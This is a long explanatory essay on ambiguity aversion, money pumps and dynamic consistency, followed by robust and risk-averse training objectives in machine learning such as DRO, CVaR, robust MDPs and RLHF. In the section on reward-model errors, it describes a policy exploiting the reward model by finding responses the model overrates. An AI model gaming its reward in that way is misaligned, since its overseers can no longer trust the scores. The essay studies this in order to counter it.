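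People who reason backward from later choices often assume that an agent would choose rationally even after making a mistake, which critics find dubious. Elga and Gustafsson don't need this assumption. If refusing to pay were rational, the agent could reach the later choices without a mistake, so it would expect to choose rationally there and take the 40. But then paying would have been better, so refusing can't be rational. The general version of the pump does require that the agent be willing to give up something, however small, because of ambiguity. Elga and Gustafsson set aside agents for whom ambiguity only breaks ties, since these agents behave the same way as some agents who don't care about ambiguity at all.

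A different sequence exploits less foresighted agents. A naive agent follows the plan it now likes best without considering whether it will follow through, and a myopic agent treats every trade as its last. Suppose such an agent starts with a sure 41 and can exchange it for the coin ticket. The naive agent accepts because it plans to keep the ticket, and the myopic agent accepts because it values the ticket at 50. After hearing whether H and U match, each swaps the ticket for 40, a certain loss of 1. Someone with another coin and another uncertain event could then repeat the sequence.

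Elga and Gustafsson conclude that ambiguity aversion is irrational if vulnerability to money pumps is a mark of irrationality. They acknowledge in a note that this condition needs support. Supporting it would require showing that suitable preferences without ambiguity aversion escape such pumps, and answering the many objections to inferring irrationality from exploitability. Their argument assumes completeness, so it does not cover agents with gaps in their preferences. Gustafsson argues elsewhere that such gaps also lead to money pumps, while Thornley holds that an agent with gaps can avoid them.

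### Multiplier preferences and trust in the coin

Whether the pump works on an agent with multiplier preferences depends on which probabilities it distrusts. Suppose it distrusts all of them, including the coin's, and its reference distribution makes U 50% likely. It then chooses like an expected-utility maximizer with exponential utility. With λ = 100, it values the coin ticket at about 38 before hearing the answer. By Bayes' rule, heads is still 50% likely after either answer, so the ticket's value doesn't change. Both before and after hearing the answer, the agent prefers a sure 40 to the ticket and the ticket to a sure 35. The pump doesn't work because these preferences never reverse.

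Now suppose the agent trusts the coin and fears error only about U. It values the ticket at 50 before it hears anything. The ticket becomes a bet on U after a match and a bet against U after a mismatch, and the agent values either bet at about 38. It would swap the ticket for 40 after either answer, so it will pay not to hear the answer. The agent is exploitable because it prefers known odds, the same preference that distinguishes it from a maximizer.

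Smooth preferences have the same weakness, though it can be milder. If an agent considers 0.3 and 0.7 equally likely values of u, and its φ is the logarithm, it values the ticket at 50 beforehand and at about 46 after either answer, so only offers between those two values would make it change its mind.

### Minimax regret and forgone options

An agent that follows minimax regret can abandon its plans without learning anything new. Its ranking of two options depends on which other options are available, and some of those disappear as it acts. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) uses this to explain procrastination. In the paper's example, a student has an exam in two days, and the exam may be hard or easy. She enjoys playing, but if the exam is hard, she gains a lot by studying on both days and loses by never studying. The payoffs below satisfy the paper's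 conditions.

| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Largest regret on day one | Day two, ignoring forgone options | Day two, counting forgone options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study both days | 11 | 0 | 9 | no longer possible | no longer possible |
| Play, then study | 5 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Play both days | 3 | 9 | 8 | 2 | 8 |

On day one, the plan to play and then study has the smallest worst-case regret, so the student plays. By day two, she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves that option out of the comparison, the best possible payoff in a hard exam falls from 11 to 5. Playing again then has the smaller worst-case regret, so she never studies. If she keeps the option in the comparison, she studies on day two as planned.

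If she ignores forgone options but foresees the result, she knows on day one that she won't study tomorrow if she plays today. She is therefore choosing between studying on both days, with a largest regret of 9, and playing on both, with a largest regret of 8. She would pay 1 to have someone make her study on day two, because this would reduce her largest regret to 7. Like the holder of the coin ticket, she would be paying for something she could have had for free.

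Halpern and Leung prove that an agent minimizing regret never reverses its plans if it learns nothing new and keeps every original option in the comparison. When it does learn something, keeping those options is still necessary but no longer enough. In another version of the example, the exam can also be short or long, and the student learns after day one whether it is hard or easy. She plans to study on day two, but whichever she learns, she will then prefer to play. The agent can rule out such reversals if its beliefs also satisfy a version of the rectangularity condition that protects maxmin agents. Halpern and Leung also cite a result by the economist Takashi Hayashi that an agent that ignores forgone options can avoid reversals only if its set of probabilities shrinks to a single distribution after the first step.

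If an agent counts forgone options, its choices depend on alternatives it can no longer take. For example, two students with the same beliefs, exam and evening ahead of them might choose differently because only one had the chance to study the day before.

### Rectangular sets of priors

Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in 2009 that ambiguity aversion leads to such absurd behavior over time that people should reconsider Ellsberg's choices. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that each kind of behavior they criticize follows from a reasonable trade-off. A theory can't combine a full range of attitudes to ambiguity with both dynamic consistency and consequentialism (deciding based only on what can still happen). Each defense of robust preferences gives up at least part of one of the three.

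The economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider restrict the range of attitudes. They showed in 2003 that a maxmin agent is dynamically consistent if its set of distributions is rectangular with respect to what it will learn. This means that if the agent combines any of its probabilities for the possible answers with any beliefs it might hold after each answer, the resulting distribution is already in the set.

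The set of distributions in the coin example isn't rectangular. One distribution makes heads 30% likely after a match and another makes it 30% likely after a mismatch, but none does both, because these require different values of u. If the agent adds the missing combinations, one of them makes heads 30% likely after either answer, and so 30% likely before the answer too. The ticket is worth 30 from the start. The agent would swap it for 40 at any time, so it has no plan that the answer would disrupt, and it won't pay to avoid the answer. But it now doubts that the coin is fair, despite knowing that it is. It also no longer prefers a bet on the coin to a bet on U, so for this pair it lacks the ambiguity aversion that Elga and Gustafsson's argument requires.

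*Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (Bastianello, Faro and Santos, 2020) describes the same change as adding members to a board of experts, each with a different probability distribution. The board chooses a policy if every expert prefers it. Otherwise, it ranks policies by their expected utility, using the most pessimistic expert's estimate for each one. To avoid decisions it will later regret, the board adds experts whose opinions combine those of the existing members. Each new expert can block a unanimous decision, so the board relies on the pessimistic rule more often. In the coin example, one new member would believe that a fair coin lands heads 30% of the time, which none of the original members believed.

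The agent also has to know which question will be answered, because a set of distributions that is rectangular for one question may not be for another. A single distribution is rectangular for every question, and so is the set of all distributions, but most sets between these extremes are not.

### Sticking to the plan

A resolute agent gives up consequentialism. It chooses a plan at the start and carries it out even if it would later prefer something else. It plans to keep the coin ticket whatever it hears, so it refuses to pay, listens to the answer and turns down the 40.

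A resolute maxmin agent never suffers a certain loss in a sequence that it has foreseen. If one plan pays less than another in every possible case, it also has a lower worst-case expected payoff, so the agent won't choose it. The agent is still averse to ambiguity, since it prefers a ticket on the coin to a ticket on U. But sticking to its plan means that, after hearing the answer, it turns down 40 for a ticket that it now values at 30. Philosophers disagree about whether it can be rational to follow a plan that one no longer prefers. A plan also doesn't help with offers that the agent did not foresee, unless the agent asks what it would have planned had it known about them.

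The agent can also update its beliefs in a way that keeps its original plan optimal. Siniscalchi describes one such rule, by Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff. In the coin example, the agent first finds the values of u for which the best plan is to keep the ticket after either answer. These run from 0.4 to 0.6, and within that range the lowest value the ticket can have after an answer is 40. The agent then discards every u that would make the ticket worth less than 40 after the answer it got. After a match, this leaves values from 0.4 to 0.7, so the ticket is worth 40 and the agent has no reason to swap.

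If the offer had been 45 instead of 40, the agent would have discarded every u below 0.45 after a match. Its opinion of the drug trial would therefore depend on the price someone offers for a ticket on a coin. Siniscalchi considers such rules logically coherent but is uneasy that an agent given the same information in two decision problems could perceive different amounts of ambiguity.

Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for research on AI alignment, gets consistency without discarding distributions in this way. When the agent rules out a branch, it remembers what it would have earned there under each distribution and adds this to the value of its remaining options. Suppose the agent hears that H and U match, and its plan for a mismatch was to keep the ticket. Before rescaling, keeping the ticket is worth

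min over u of [50u + 50(1 − u)] = 50,

where 50u comes from the match and 50(1 − u) from the mismatch that did not happen. Swapping it for 40 is worth

min over u of [20 + 50(1 − u)] = 35.

The agent keeps the ticket because a low u, which hurts it after a match, would have helped it after a mismatch. This choice depends on what it had planned to do after a mismatch. If it had planned to swap, the remembered payoff would be 20 whatever u is, and swapping after a match would be worth 40, while keeping the ticket would be worth only 35. The agent therefore has to know what it would have done in events that never occurred and let payoffs it can no longer receive affect its choice.

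### Whether refusing information is reasonable

Siniscalchi also defends sophisticated agents, who accept that their preferences will change and plan around it. In his view, an agent that pays 1 to hear nothing is paying to commit itself to keeping the ticket, much as a smoker throws away cigarettes to avoid smoking them later. If the agent could commit to any plan in advance, information could never hurt it, because it could commit to ignoring what it heard.

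In one of his examples, the agent gains nothing from valuable information. A version of Ellsberg's urn holds 30 black balls and 60 that are red or yellow in unknown proportion. The agent can bet on red or on "black or yellow" for a prize of 10. Without information it chooses "black or yellow", which is worth 3.3 in the worst case. If it can first learn whether the ball is yellow, its best plan is to choose "black or yellow" when the ball is yellow and red when it isn't. This plan wins two thirds of the time, so it is worth 6.7. But once the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, black is at least one third likely, while red may have no chance. The agent therefore chooses "black or yellow" whatever it learns, which is still worth only 3.3 in the worst case.

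Al-Najjar and Weinstein had already rejected the comparison with smoking. They regarded a craving as a physical fact a person has to live with, whereas a set of probabilities is a tool the person built and can revise. Siniscalchi answers that people are free to drop a model whose recommendations they dislike. He thinks that if they keep the same preferences after reflection, a critic who calls them unreasonable is only expressing a taste. This may answer the charge of irrationality, but the agent still loses the 1 it paid.

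Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, objects that critics judge an agent by a decision problem it may not have had in mind. Someone who values the coin ticket at 50 may not expect to learn whether H and U match. Hill proves that if this person expects to learn exactly that, and their present preferences agree with those they expect to have, their set of distributions must be rectangular. On this view, a person who makes Ellsberg's choices may be consistent but expect to learn something other than what the critic assumes.

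Hill compares acquiring information to buying property insurance, where the probability of damage may depend on the policy one buys. Choosing to hear an answer similarly affects what the agent expects to believe, so the agent should evaluate hearing and not hearing with different sets of distributions. Hill proves that a dynamically consistent agent always welcomes information if choosing to receive it leaves the agent's set of distributions the same or smaller. He interprets a refusal to mean that the agent expects to miss other information if it accepts.

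That is hard to believe of the coin ticket, where the answer doesn't replace anything. Hill's condition would require a rectangular set made up entirely of distributions the agent already considered, and the only such sets here contain a single value of u. So the agent would have to either choose like an expected-utility maximizer in this problem or adopt distributions that contradict what it knows about the coin.

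### How people choose in experiments

Bleichrodt, Eichberger and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Dynamic Consistency and Consequentialism Under Ambiguity*, tested 157 people on a problem in which information removes a hedge. A bag held 200 numbered cards. Of the 100 odd-numbered cards, 33 were red and the rest were blue or yellow in unknown proportions. The even-numbered cards had the same mix. Each subject chose a winning color for odd cards and another for even cards. Someone who chose blue for odd cards and yellow for even ones had 67 winning cards whatever the proportions, while someone who chose red for both had 66. The subjects then heard whether the drawn card was odd or even and chose again, when only red had known odds.

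The researchers classified 51 subjects as ambiguity-averse. Of these, 47% violated dynamic consistency and 26% violated consequentialism. Of the 22 who had chosen the hedge, 17 switched to red after hearing whether the number was odd or even. The researchers assume these subjects would also have switched after the other answer, in which case they exchanged 67 winning cards for 66. Another 19 ambiguity-averse subjects violated neither principle, but 18 of them had chosen red for both kinds of card from the start. They were consistent because they had already accepted the slightly worse odds, much as an agent with a rectangular set undervalues the coin ticket from the beginning.

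The difference between the two bets was worth only five cents. The subjects also didn't know they would choose again, so the experiment can't show whether they would have planned around their change of mind. In *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity* (Caferra, Hey and colleagues, 2023), participants learned about both stages in advance. They divided €40 between two outcomes of unknown probability, then divided whatever they had placed on the outcome that occurred. The researchers classified a significant proportion as resolute, sophisticated or expected-utility maximizers, and therefore not dynamically inconsistent. Their method is better at identifying myopic people than at telling the other types apart. In simulations, it recognized every myopic participant but classified 30% of the sophisticated ones as resolute.

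### What an exploiter needs

A sophisticated agent with the right preferences will pay someone to withhold information only if other conditions also hold. The person charging it must find one event with a known chance and another with an unknown chance, learn whether the two match before the agent does, and ensure the agent hears the answer unless it pays. The agent must also face a tempting offer to swap afterward. If it can stop listening for free, or give up the right to swap, it has no reason to pay.

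An agent can lose without an exploiter if the information arrives by itself. The coin ticket is worth 50 on average over both answers, whatever the true value of u, but the maxmin agent takes 40 after either answer. If one decision in a hundred has this structure, the average loss is 0.1 per decision, which may be small compared with the ruinous errors the agent avoids elsewhere. A rival who controls what the agent hears and what it can trade could create such situations much more often.

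According to Grace's argument, losses like these give an agent, or the process that shapes it, a reason to change. But the agent can stop the losses without becoming an expected-utility maximizer. It can stick to its plans, remember the branches it has ruled out, or enlarge its set of distributions, and still be averse to ambiguity in many choices. Selection against exploitable agents could therefore leave both maximizers and robust agents that keep to their plans.

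## How machine-learning systems are trained to be robust or risk-averse, and what it costs

Which agents survive selection depends on the measure used to select them. In machine learning, developers write this measure as an objective, a formula to be maximized or minimized during training. The objective is usually an average, but researchers have also built objectives that give bad cases extra weight. Their experiments give some idea of what is given up for this protection.

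### Averages and reweighted averages

A model that learns from labeled examples has a loss on each one, which is a number for how wrong its answer is. Ordinary training looks for the settings θ that minimize the average loss

(1/n) × [ℓ₁(θ) + ℓ₂(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)].

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives rewards, and learns to maximize its expected return, meaning the average total of those rewards.

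Distributionally robust optimization replaces the average with a worst case over data distributions near the observed one. If P is the observed distribution, D measures distance and ρ is the largest distance allowed, training solves

min over θ of [ max over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of E_Q[ℓ(θ)] ].

When D is the relative entropy, the worst distribution has the same exponential form as the adverse distribution in multiplier preferences:

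qᵢ = pᵢ exp(ℓᵢ/λ) / Σⱼ pⱼ exp(ℓⱼ/λ).

Here λ shrinks as the allowed distance grows. Raising an example's loss by λ multiplies its weight by e, or about 2.7. Suppose a dataset has three kinds of examples.

| Kind of example | Share of the data | Loss | Weight when ρ = 0.20 (λ = 1) | Weight when ρ = 1.26 (λ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 0.2 | 61% | 28% |
| Medium | 15% | 0.5 | 16% | 9% |
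| Hard | 5% | 2.0 | 23% | 63% |

At the larger distance, 5% of the examples account for nearly two thirds of the objective. This helps if those examples are hard because they are unusual, but if they are hard because their labels are wrong, the model mostly learns labeling errors.

### Worst groups and altered images

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns that training for the worst case among all nearby distributions can make a model too pessimistic, because some of those distributions are implausible. If developers know which groups matter, they can consider only mixtures of those groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on one group, so training minimizes the largest average loss of any group.

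Suppose 95% of the cows in a set of photographs stand on grass and 5% on sand. A classifier that relies on the background recognizes 99% of the cows on grass and 40% of those on sand, for an average of 96%. One that relies on the animal recognizes 95% and 90%, for an average of just under 95%. Ordinary training favors the first classifier, while group-robust training favors the second, which is about one point less accurate on average but 50 points more accurate on the worst group.

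The method can fail with large neural networks, which can fit every group's training examples almost perfectly and still do badly on new examples from the worst group. The 2019 paper shows that this gap stays large without enough regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its training data. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) adds that if one group has much noisier labels than the others, the learner may badly overfit to that noise.

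Adversarial training prepares an image classifier for an opponent who can slightly alter each image. It minimizes the average, over the training images, of the highest loss that any permitted alteration can cause. Researchers found early on that this usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a classifier can use either one sturdy cue that is right 90% of the time and that the opponent can't change, or many faint cues that together are right 99% of the time but that the opponent can reverse without visibly changing the image. Ordinary training includes no altered images, so it picks the faint cues, and the classifier fails on nearly every altered image. Adversarial training picks the sturdy cue, which lowers accuracy on unaltered images by nine points. The sturdy cue would have the higher average accuracy if opponents altered more than about 9% of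 the images the classifier was used on.

### Planning for the worst environment

Reinforcement learning usually treats the environment as a Markov decision process. In each state, the agent picks an action, gets a reward, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The agent has to estimate these probabilities, and in a robust Markov decision process it considers a set of possible values. According to the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), this set might contain all values plausible given a limited record of past transitions. The agent looks for the policy (its rule for choosing actions) with the highest expected return under the worst member of the set.

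The value of a state satisfies

V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × min over P in U(s, a) of E_P[V(s′)] ],

where r is the reward, γ discounts later rewards, s′ is the next state and U(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities allowed for that state and action. The equation assumes that the set is rectangular, so the worst case in one state doesn't restrict the worst case in another. An agent can solve it by starting with any values and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each round brings the values closer to the solution, as *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

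Suppose a factory can run a machine without maintenance or service it every day. A breakdown ends production for good, and γ is 0.9.

| | Earnings per day | Estimated daily chance of breakdown | Range considered | Value at the estimate | Value in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run without service | 10 | 5% | 2% to 10% | 69.0 | 52.6 |
| Service daily | 8 | 2% | 1% to 3% | 67.8 | 63.0 |

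Unlike an ordinary agent, a robust agent doesn't skip the service. It loses less than 2% if the estimates are right and comes out about 20% ahead if the worst case holds.

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the problem as a game in which a second player chooses the transition probabilities to hurt the agent. But as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, the wind doesn't respond to a drone's policy, so planning only for the worst wind may be too conservative. Several policies can also have the same worst-case performance while one of them does better in milder weather. The paper proposes choosing, among the policies with the best worst-case performance, one that no other policy dominates, which improves on the usual choice without reducing worst-case performance.

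### CVaR and exponential risk

An agent can also be cautious when it trusts its probabilities. Suppose one policy, Bold, returns 10 in nine cases out of ten and −50 in the tenth, while another, Steady, always returns 3. Bold has the higher average, 4, so ordinary training favors it.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average result within the worst stated fraction of cases. Half of Bold's worst 20% of cases return −50 and the other half return 10, so its CVaR at 20% is −20, against 3 for Steady. For training, developers often use the equivalent formula

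CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − E[max(η − Z, 0)] / α },

where Z is the return, α is the fraction and η is a threshold that the system can learn. With η at 10, Bold falls short by 60 in one case of ten, or by 6 on average. Dividing by 0.2 gives 30, and 10 − 30 is −20. For any α of at least 10%, Bold's CVaR is 10 − 6/α, so it beats Steady only if α is above about 86%.

CVaR is also a distributionally robust objective. It equals the lowest average return over all distributions that make no case more than 1/α times as likely as before. At α = 20%, the probability of the bad case can rise from 10% to at most 50%, which again gives −20.

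The exponential, or entropic, objective is

−(1/β) × log E[exp(−βZ)],

which is the value that multiplier preferences give an option when λ = 1/β.

| β | Value of Bold | Effective weight on the −50 case |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.0 | 10% |
| 0.005 | 3.1 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 2.1 | 17% |
| 0.02 | −0.4 | 27% |
| 0.05 | −11.4 | 69% |

Under this objective, a larger loss gets more weight, whereas with CVaR at 20%, the bad case would get half the weight whether it returned −50 or −5,000.

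Risk-sensitive training does not always make a system cautious, because reversing the sign of β makes the objective favor gambles. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) describes an exponential objective for language models in which a positive parameter encourages risk-seeking. Risk-seeking can make sense when someone can check the answers and needs only one to be good. For example, a method that solves a problem one time in ten will solve it at least once in twenty independent attempts about 88% of the time.

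### Why a fixed CVaR target is inconsistent over time

Suppose an agent gets 100 on 80% of days without having to choose, and on the other 20% it must choose between Bold and Steady. It judges its plans by the worst 20% of cases. Before it knows what kind of day it is, the worst 20% are exactly the days when it must choose. Bold averages 4 on those days and Steady averages 3, so the agent plans to take Bold.

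When such a day arrives, the agent applies the same 20% to the outcomes that are still possible. Bold is now worth −20, so the agent chooses Steady. It abandons its plan even though it knew from the start that such days would come.

To keep to the plan, the agent has to change its risk level as it goes. Once good days are no longer possible, it should count all the remaining cases, not just the worst fifth. Alternatively, it can apply CVaR at every step to the values it has already worked out for the next step. It then plans from the beginning to take Steady. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a result that only risk measures built up step by step in this way are consistent over time. This method can be more pessimistic. It gives a plan to take Bold a value of −20, although the agent's worst fifth of days would average 4. The exponential objective is also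 consistent if the agent doesn't discount later rewards, because an average of exponentials can be taken in stages without changing the result.

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, works backward from the last decision. A popular shortcut for handling a changing risk level is to add the current level to the state and work backward as usual. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that this can give the wrong answer however finely the program divides the risk levels.

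In their counterexample, the agent has no choice half the time and gets 10. Otherwise it chooses between a sure 0 and a gamble that pays 100 with probability 60% and −50 with probability 40%. Its goal is to maximize its average payoff over the worst half of cases. That average is 0 if it takes the sure 0. It is −14 if it gambles, because the worst half then consists of all the −50s and some of the 10s. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the shortcut gives 4.

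The mistake is in the order of moves. One can calculate CVaR as a game in which an opponent shifts probability between the two situations. In the real problem, the agent commits to a policy before the opponent shifts the probabilities. The shortcut lets the agent choose after seeing the shift, so it overestimates how well the agent can do. Hau and colleagues' finding contradicts optimality claims in several papers and affects applications such as motion planning for automated vehicles.

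The shortcut does work for evaluating a fixed policy, but the published version for entropic value at risk (the worst average over a relative-entropy ball) was wrong even for that. Methods that track the total reward so far avoid the problem, but they must handle a continuous range of totals, and many researchers consider them too slow. Even with a correct method, the best policy may depend on the whole history, whereas a maximizer of expected return needs only the current state.

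### Robustness from an entropy bonus

Some ordinary training methods already protect against certain errors. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for unpredictability, measured by the entropy H(π) of the policy π. For a single choice, the bonus satisfies

H(π) = min over Δ of { E_π[−Δ(a)] + log Σₐ exp(Δ(a)) }.

One can interpret the entropy bonus as the effect of an opponent who lowers the reward of each action a by Δ(a) and incurs a penalty for doing so. The opponent's best move is Δ(a) = log π(a), which lowers the rewards of frequent actions relative to rare ones. An agent that always takes the same action is the most vulnerable, so it does better to vary its actions. In *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021), Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine used this kind of reasoning to connect the entropy bonus to worst-case performance under changed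 rewards and changed environments. Their result covers only some robust RL problems.

*If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) proved a converse for rewards. For any set of reward functions, there is a single reward function for which maximum-entropy training gives a policy that is optimal in the worst case over that set. The proof sets this reward to log π*(a | s), where π* is the robust policy, so finding the reward this way requires solving the robust problem first.

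A similar bonus is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a widely used method for fine-tuning language models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to maximize

E[reward] − β × KL(π‖π_ref),

where π_ref is the model before this stage and KL is the relative entropy. By the same algebra, the penalty represents an opponent who lowers the rewards of responses that have become more common than they were in the original model. Standard RLHF is therefore slightly robust to errors in the reward model.

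### Errors in the reward model

This protection is often too weak. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual pattern, in which the reward model's score keeps rising as training continues, while the score from a better, held-out reward model rises at first and then falls. This is another case of the optimizer's curse, because training searches a vast number of responses and finds those that the reward model overrates.

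A developer can train several reward models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine their scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. If three models score one response 6, 6 and 6 and another 9, 9 and 2, the second response has the higher mean but the first has the higher minimum. Subtracting a tenth of the variance from the mean also puts the first response ahead, 6 to about 5.6.

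Wang and colleagues compared such methods on a language model with half a billion parameters. For each method, they recorded the highest improvement on the held-out reward model, averaged over five runs. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that raise the average reward.

| Training method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Smallest worst-case regret | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Several reward models, mean minus variance | 1.00 |
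| Several reward models, mean | 0.94 |
| Highest worst-case value | 0.79 |

The two worst-case methods had the same information about possible errors, but one came first and the other last. The theory behind them helps explain why. Suppose a reward model scores three possible responses 3, 2 and 0, and its errors may add up to 2 points. If the language model maximizes its worst-case value, it must guard against its most common response being overrated by 2 points. It does best by giving each of the top two responses half the time, which ignores the difference between their scores. If it minimizes its worst-case regret, it must guard against a response that it gives too rarely being underrated by 2 points. It then gives the best response 75% of the time and the second best 25%. If the original scores were right, the first policy averages 2.5 points and the second 2.75.

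Wang and colleagues prove that the regret method does at least as well as the other whenever the reward model ranks the responses correctly. Their experiment is less conclusive. A simpler version of the regret method reached only 1.17, below both standard algorithms, so the method's success depended on refinements. They also tuned its settings with a stronger reward model and evaluated the final responses with another reward model rather than human raters.

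Robust training can also guard against changes in the questions a model will face. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) trained reward models to handle data distributions up to a distance ρ from the training data. They used the total variation distance, under which the worst case is a shift of a share ρ of the weight in each batch from the easiest examples to the hardest. They tested whether the reward models could identify the better of two responses in an outside benchmark.

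| Distance ρ | Average score | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 72.3 | 66.8 |
| 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 |
| 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 |
| 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 |
| 1.0 | 46.4 | 44.7 |

A little robustness improved the reasoning score, but the average score rose by only 0.6 points, about the size of the standard errors, and the score on difficult chat questions fell from 45.0 to 42.5. Too much robustness reduced the reward model to chance performance at a distance of 1.0, where all the weight in each batch can go to one example.

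The right distance also varied with the method. Mandal and colleagues made a robust version of direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. On test questions from the same source as the training data, its score rose steadily from 60.9 with ordinary training to 64.5 at a distance of 1.0. On one of two outside tests, the same setting lowered the score from 69.2 to 64.5. A developer relying on the first test alone would have chosen the worst setting for the second. Mandal and colleagues say it isn't clear why robust training should improve reasoning.

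### Training on the worst responses

CVaR training concentrates on a model's worst outputs. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, used it to train GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older language models, to continue movie reviews positively and complete provocative text without toxic language. Training on only the worst 5% of responses from the start would leave five examples in a batch of 100, all of them failures. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore began with models already fine-tuned on good examples, used whole batches at first, and gradually narrowed training to the worst cases. They report better results than standard RLHF, especially on the riskiest prompts.

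But a higher score doesn't always mean a better response. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer calls a movie awful and its plot stupid, and the risk-averse model continues the review by calling the acting fantastic. This raises the sentiment score but makes the review contradict itself.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a model with only 70 million parameters at several risk levels. The table compares training on the worst 10% of responses with training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary training. Higher scores are better.

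| Task | Score on the worst 20%, trained on 10% | Same, trained on 90% | Score on the worst 80%, trained on 10% | Same, trained on 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful answers | 8.48 | 5.57 | 9.14 | 8.74 |
| Positive movie reviews | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Avoiding toxic text | −0.105 | −0.292 | −0.086 | −0.094 |

Training on the worst cases led to a tradeoff only on the movie reviews, where it raised the score in the worst fifth by 0.37 but lowered the score over the worst 80% by 0.10. That loss is uncertain, since these scores varied by about 0.25 between runs. On the other two tasks, training on the worst cases also slightly improved the worst-80% score. This would be surprising with perfect optimization, because a model trained on the worst 90% is optimized for almost exactly what the worst-80% score measures. The likely explanation is that training on the worst 90% hadn't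 found the best policy, and that working on hard cases helped. In that situation, a developer can gain robustness without losing broader performance.

Liu and colleagues also trained a single model that takes the risk level as an input, so users could ask for more caution in medical advice than in casual conversation. On harmful answers, it scored 8.54 on the worst 20% and 9.19 on the worst 80%, about as well as separate models trained for each level. Putting the risk level in the prompt of a model without this training worked much worse.

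Researchers have tried related objectives on larger models. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) reports gains for two 8-billion-parameter models on most tests with unfamiliar mathematics and programming problems. It covers only single exchanges and offers no formal guarantee against worst-case safety failures.

### What training rewards now

These studies don't establish whether leading developers train their main models on worst-case or tail objectives. Most come from universities and use models far smaller than the leading ones. Developers rarely publish their full training methods. The standard published form of RLHF maximizes average reward with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

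Rare failures have little effect on an average score. Suppose a model makes a serious mistake once in 10,000 responses, and each mistake lowers that response's score by 100 points. This lowers the average by 0.01, so a friendlier tone that adds 0.02 to every response raises the average twice as much as eliminating the mistake would. Under CVaR at 1%, which averages only the worst 1% of responses, eliminating the mistake raises the score by 1 point, while the friendlier tone still adds 0.02.

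Developers can get much of the same effect without changing the objective. If testers find prompts that reliably trigger the mistake and make these 1% of the training prompts, the mistake lowers the average score by a full point, so ordinary training tends to remove it. Much of the pressure toward robustness probably comes from such choices of data, environments and penalties. If so, training for average score rewards robustness mainly where developers have included the relevant failures in their training and tests.

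Tail objectives also depend on which cases appear in training. If a training run samples 5,000 responses, a one-in-10,000 mistake has about a 61% chance of never appearing, and CVaR can't give extra weight to a response the model didn't produce. A relative-entropy ball around the training data also leaves out any case missing from the data.

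## Whether robust competence requires one world model and one goal

Training a system to perform well in many conditions may also determine what it has to represent internally. An expected-utility maximizer has a single model of the world, its probability distribution, and a single goal, its utility function. Recent theorems give good reasons to expect something like the single model in any agent that performs well in enough situations, but no reason to expect the single goal. For example, a taxi driver who can reach any address in a city needs one map of it, but gets a new destination from every passenger.

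### Adapting to changed conditions takes a causal model

A causal model describes which things tend to occur together and what would happen if someone changed part of the system. In a factory, high thermometer readings may occur alongside cracked parts, but holding a match to the thermometer raises the reading without cracking anything. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it can adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment.

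Suppose an inspector must ship or hold each part without seeing whether it is cracked. She earns a point for shipping a good part or holding a cracked one, so she should ship as long as fewer than half the parts are cracked. Her manager tells her that he has deliberately cracked a random share r of the parts. If a share p would have been cracked anyway, the total share cracked is r + (1 − r)p. An inspector who always chooses correctly starts holding parts when this total passes one half. If she switches at r = 37.5%, p must be 20%, so an observer who knows her goal can work out the original crack rate from her choices. Similar tests with the oven and the thermometer show which of them affects cracking. Richens and Everitt's proof likewise uses the points at which the best choice changes to reconstruct the whole causal model.

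The theorem requires the agent to choose well after every mixture of local changes to every variable in the environment, although the agent is told what has changed. Its decisions must not affect the conditions that determine its payoff, so the theorem covers the inspector but not someone driving a car. Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended to such cases. The theorem also excludes some finely balanced environments. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best ones, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to the agent's regret, and weak causal links may be missing.

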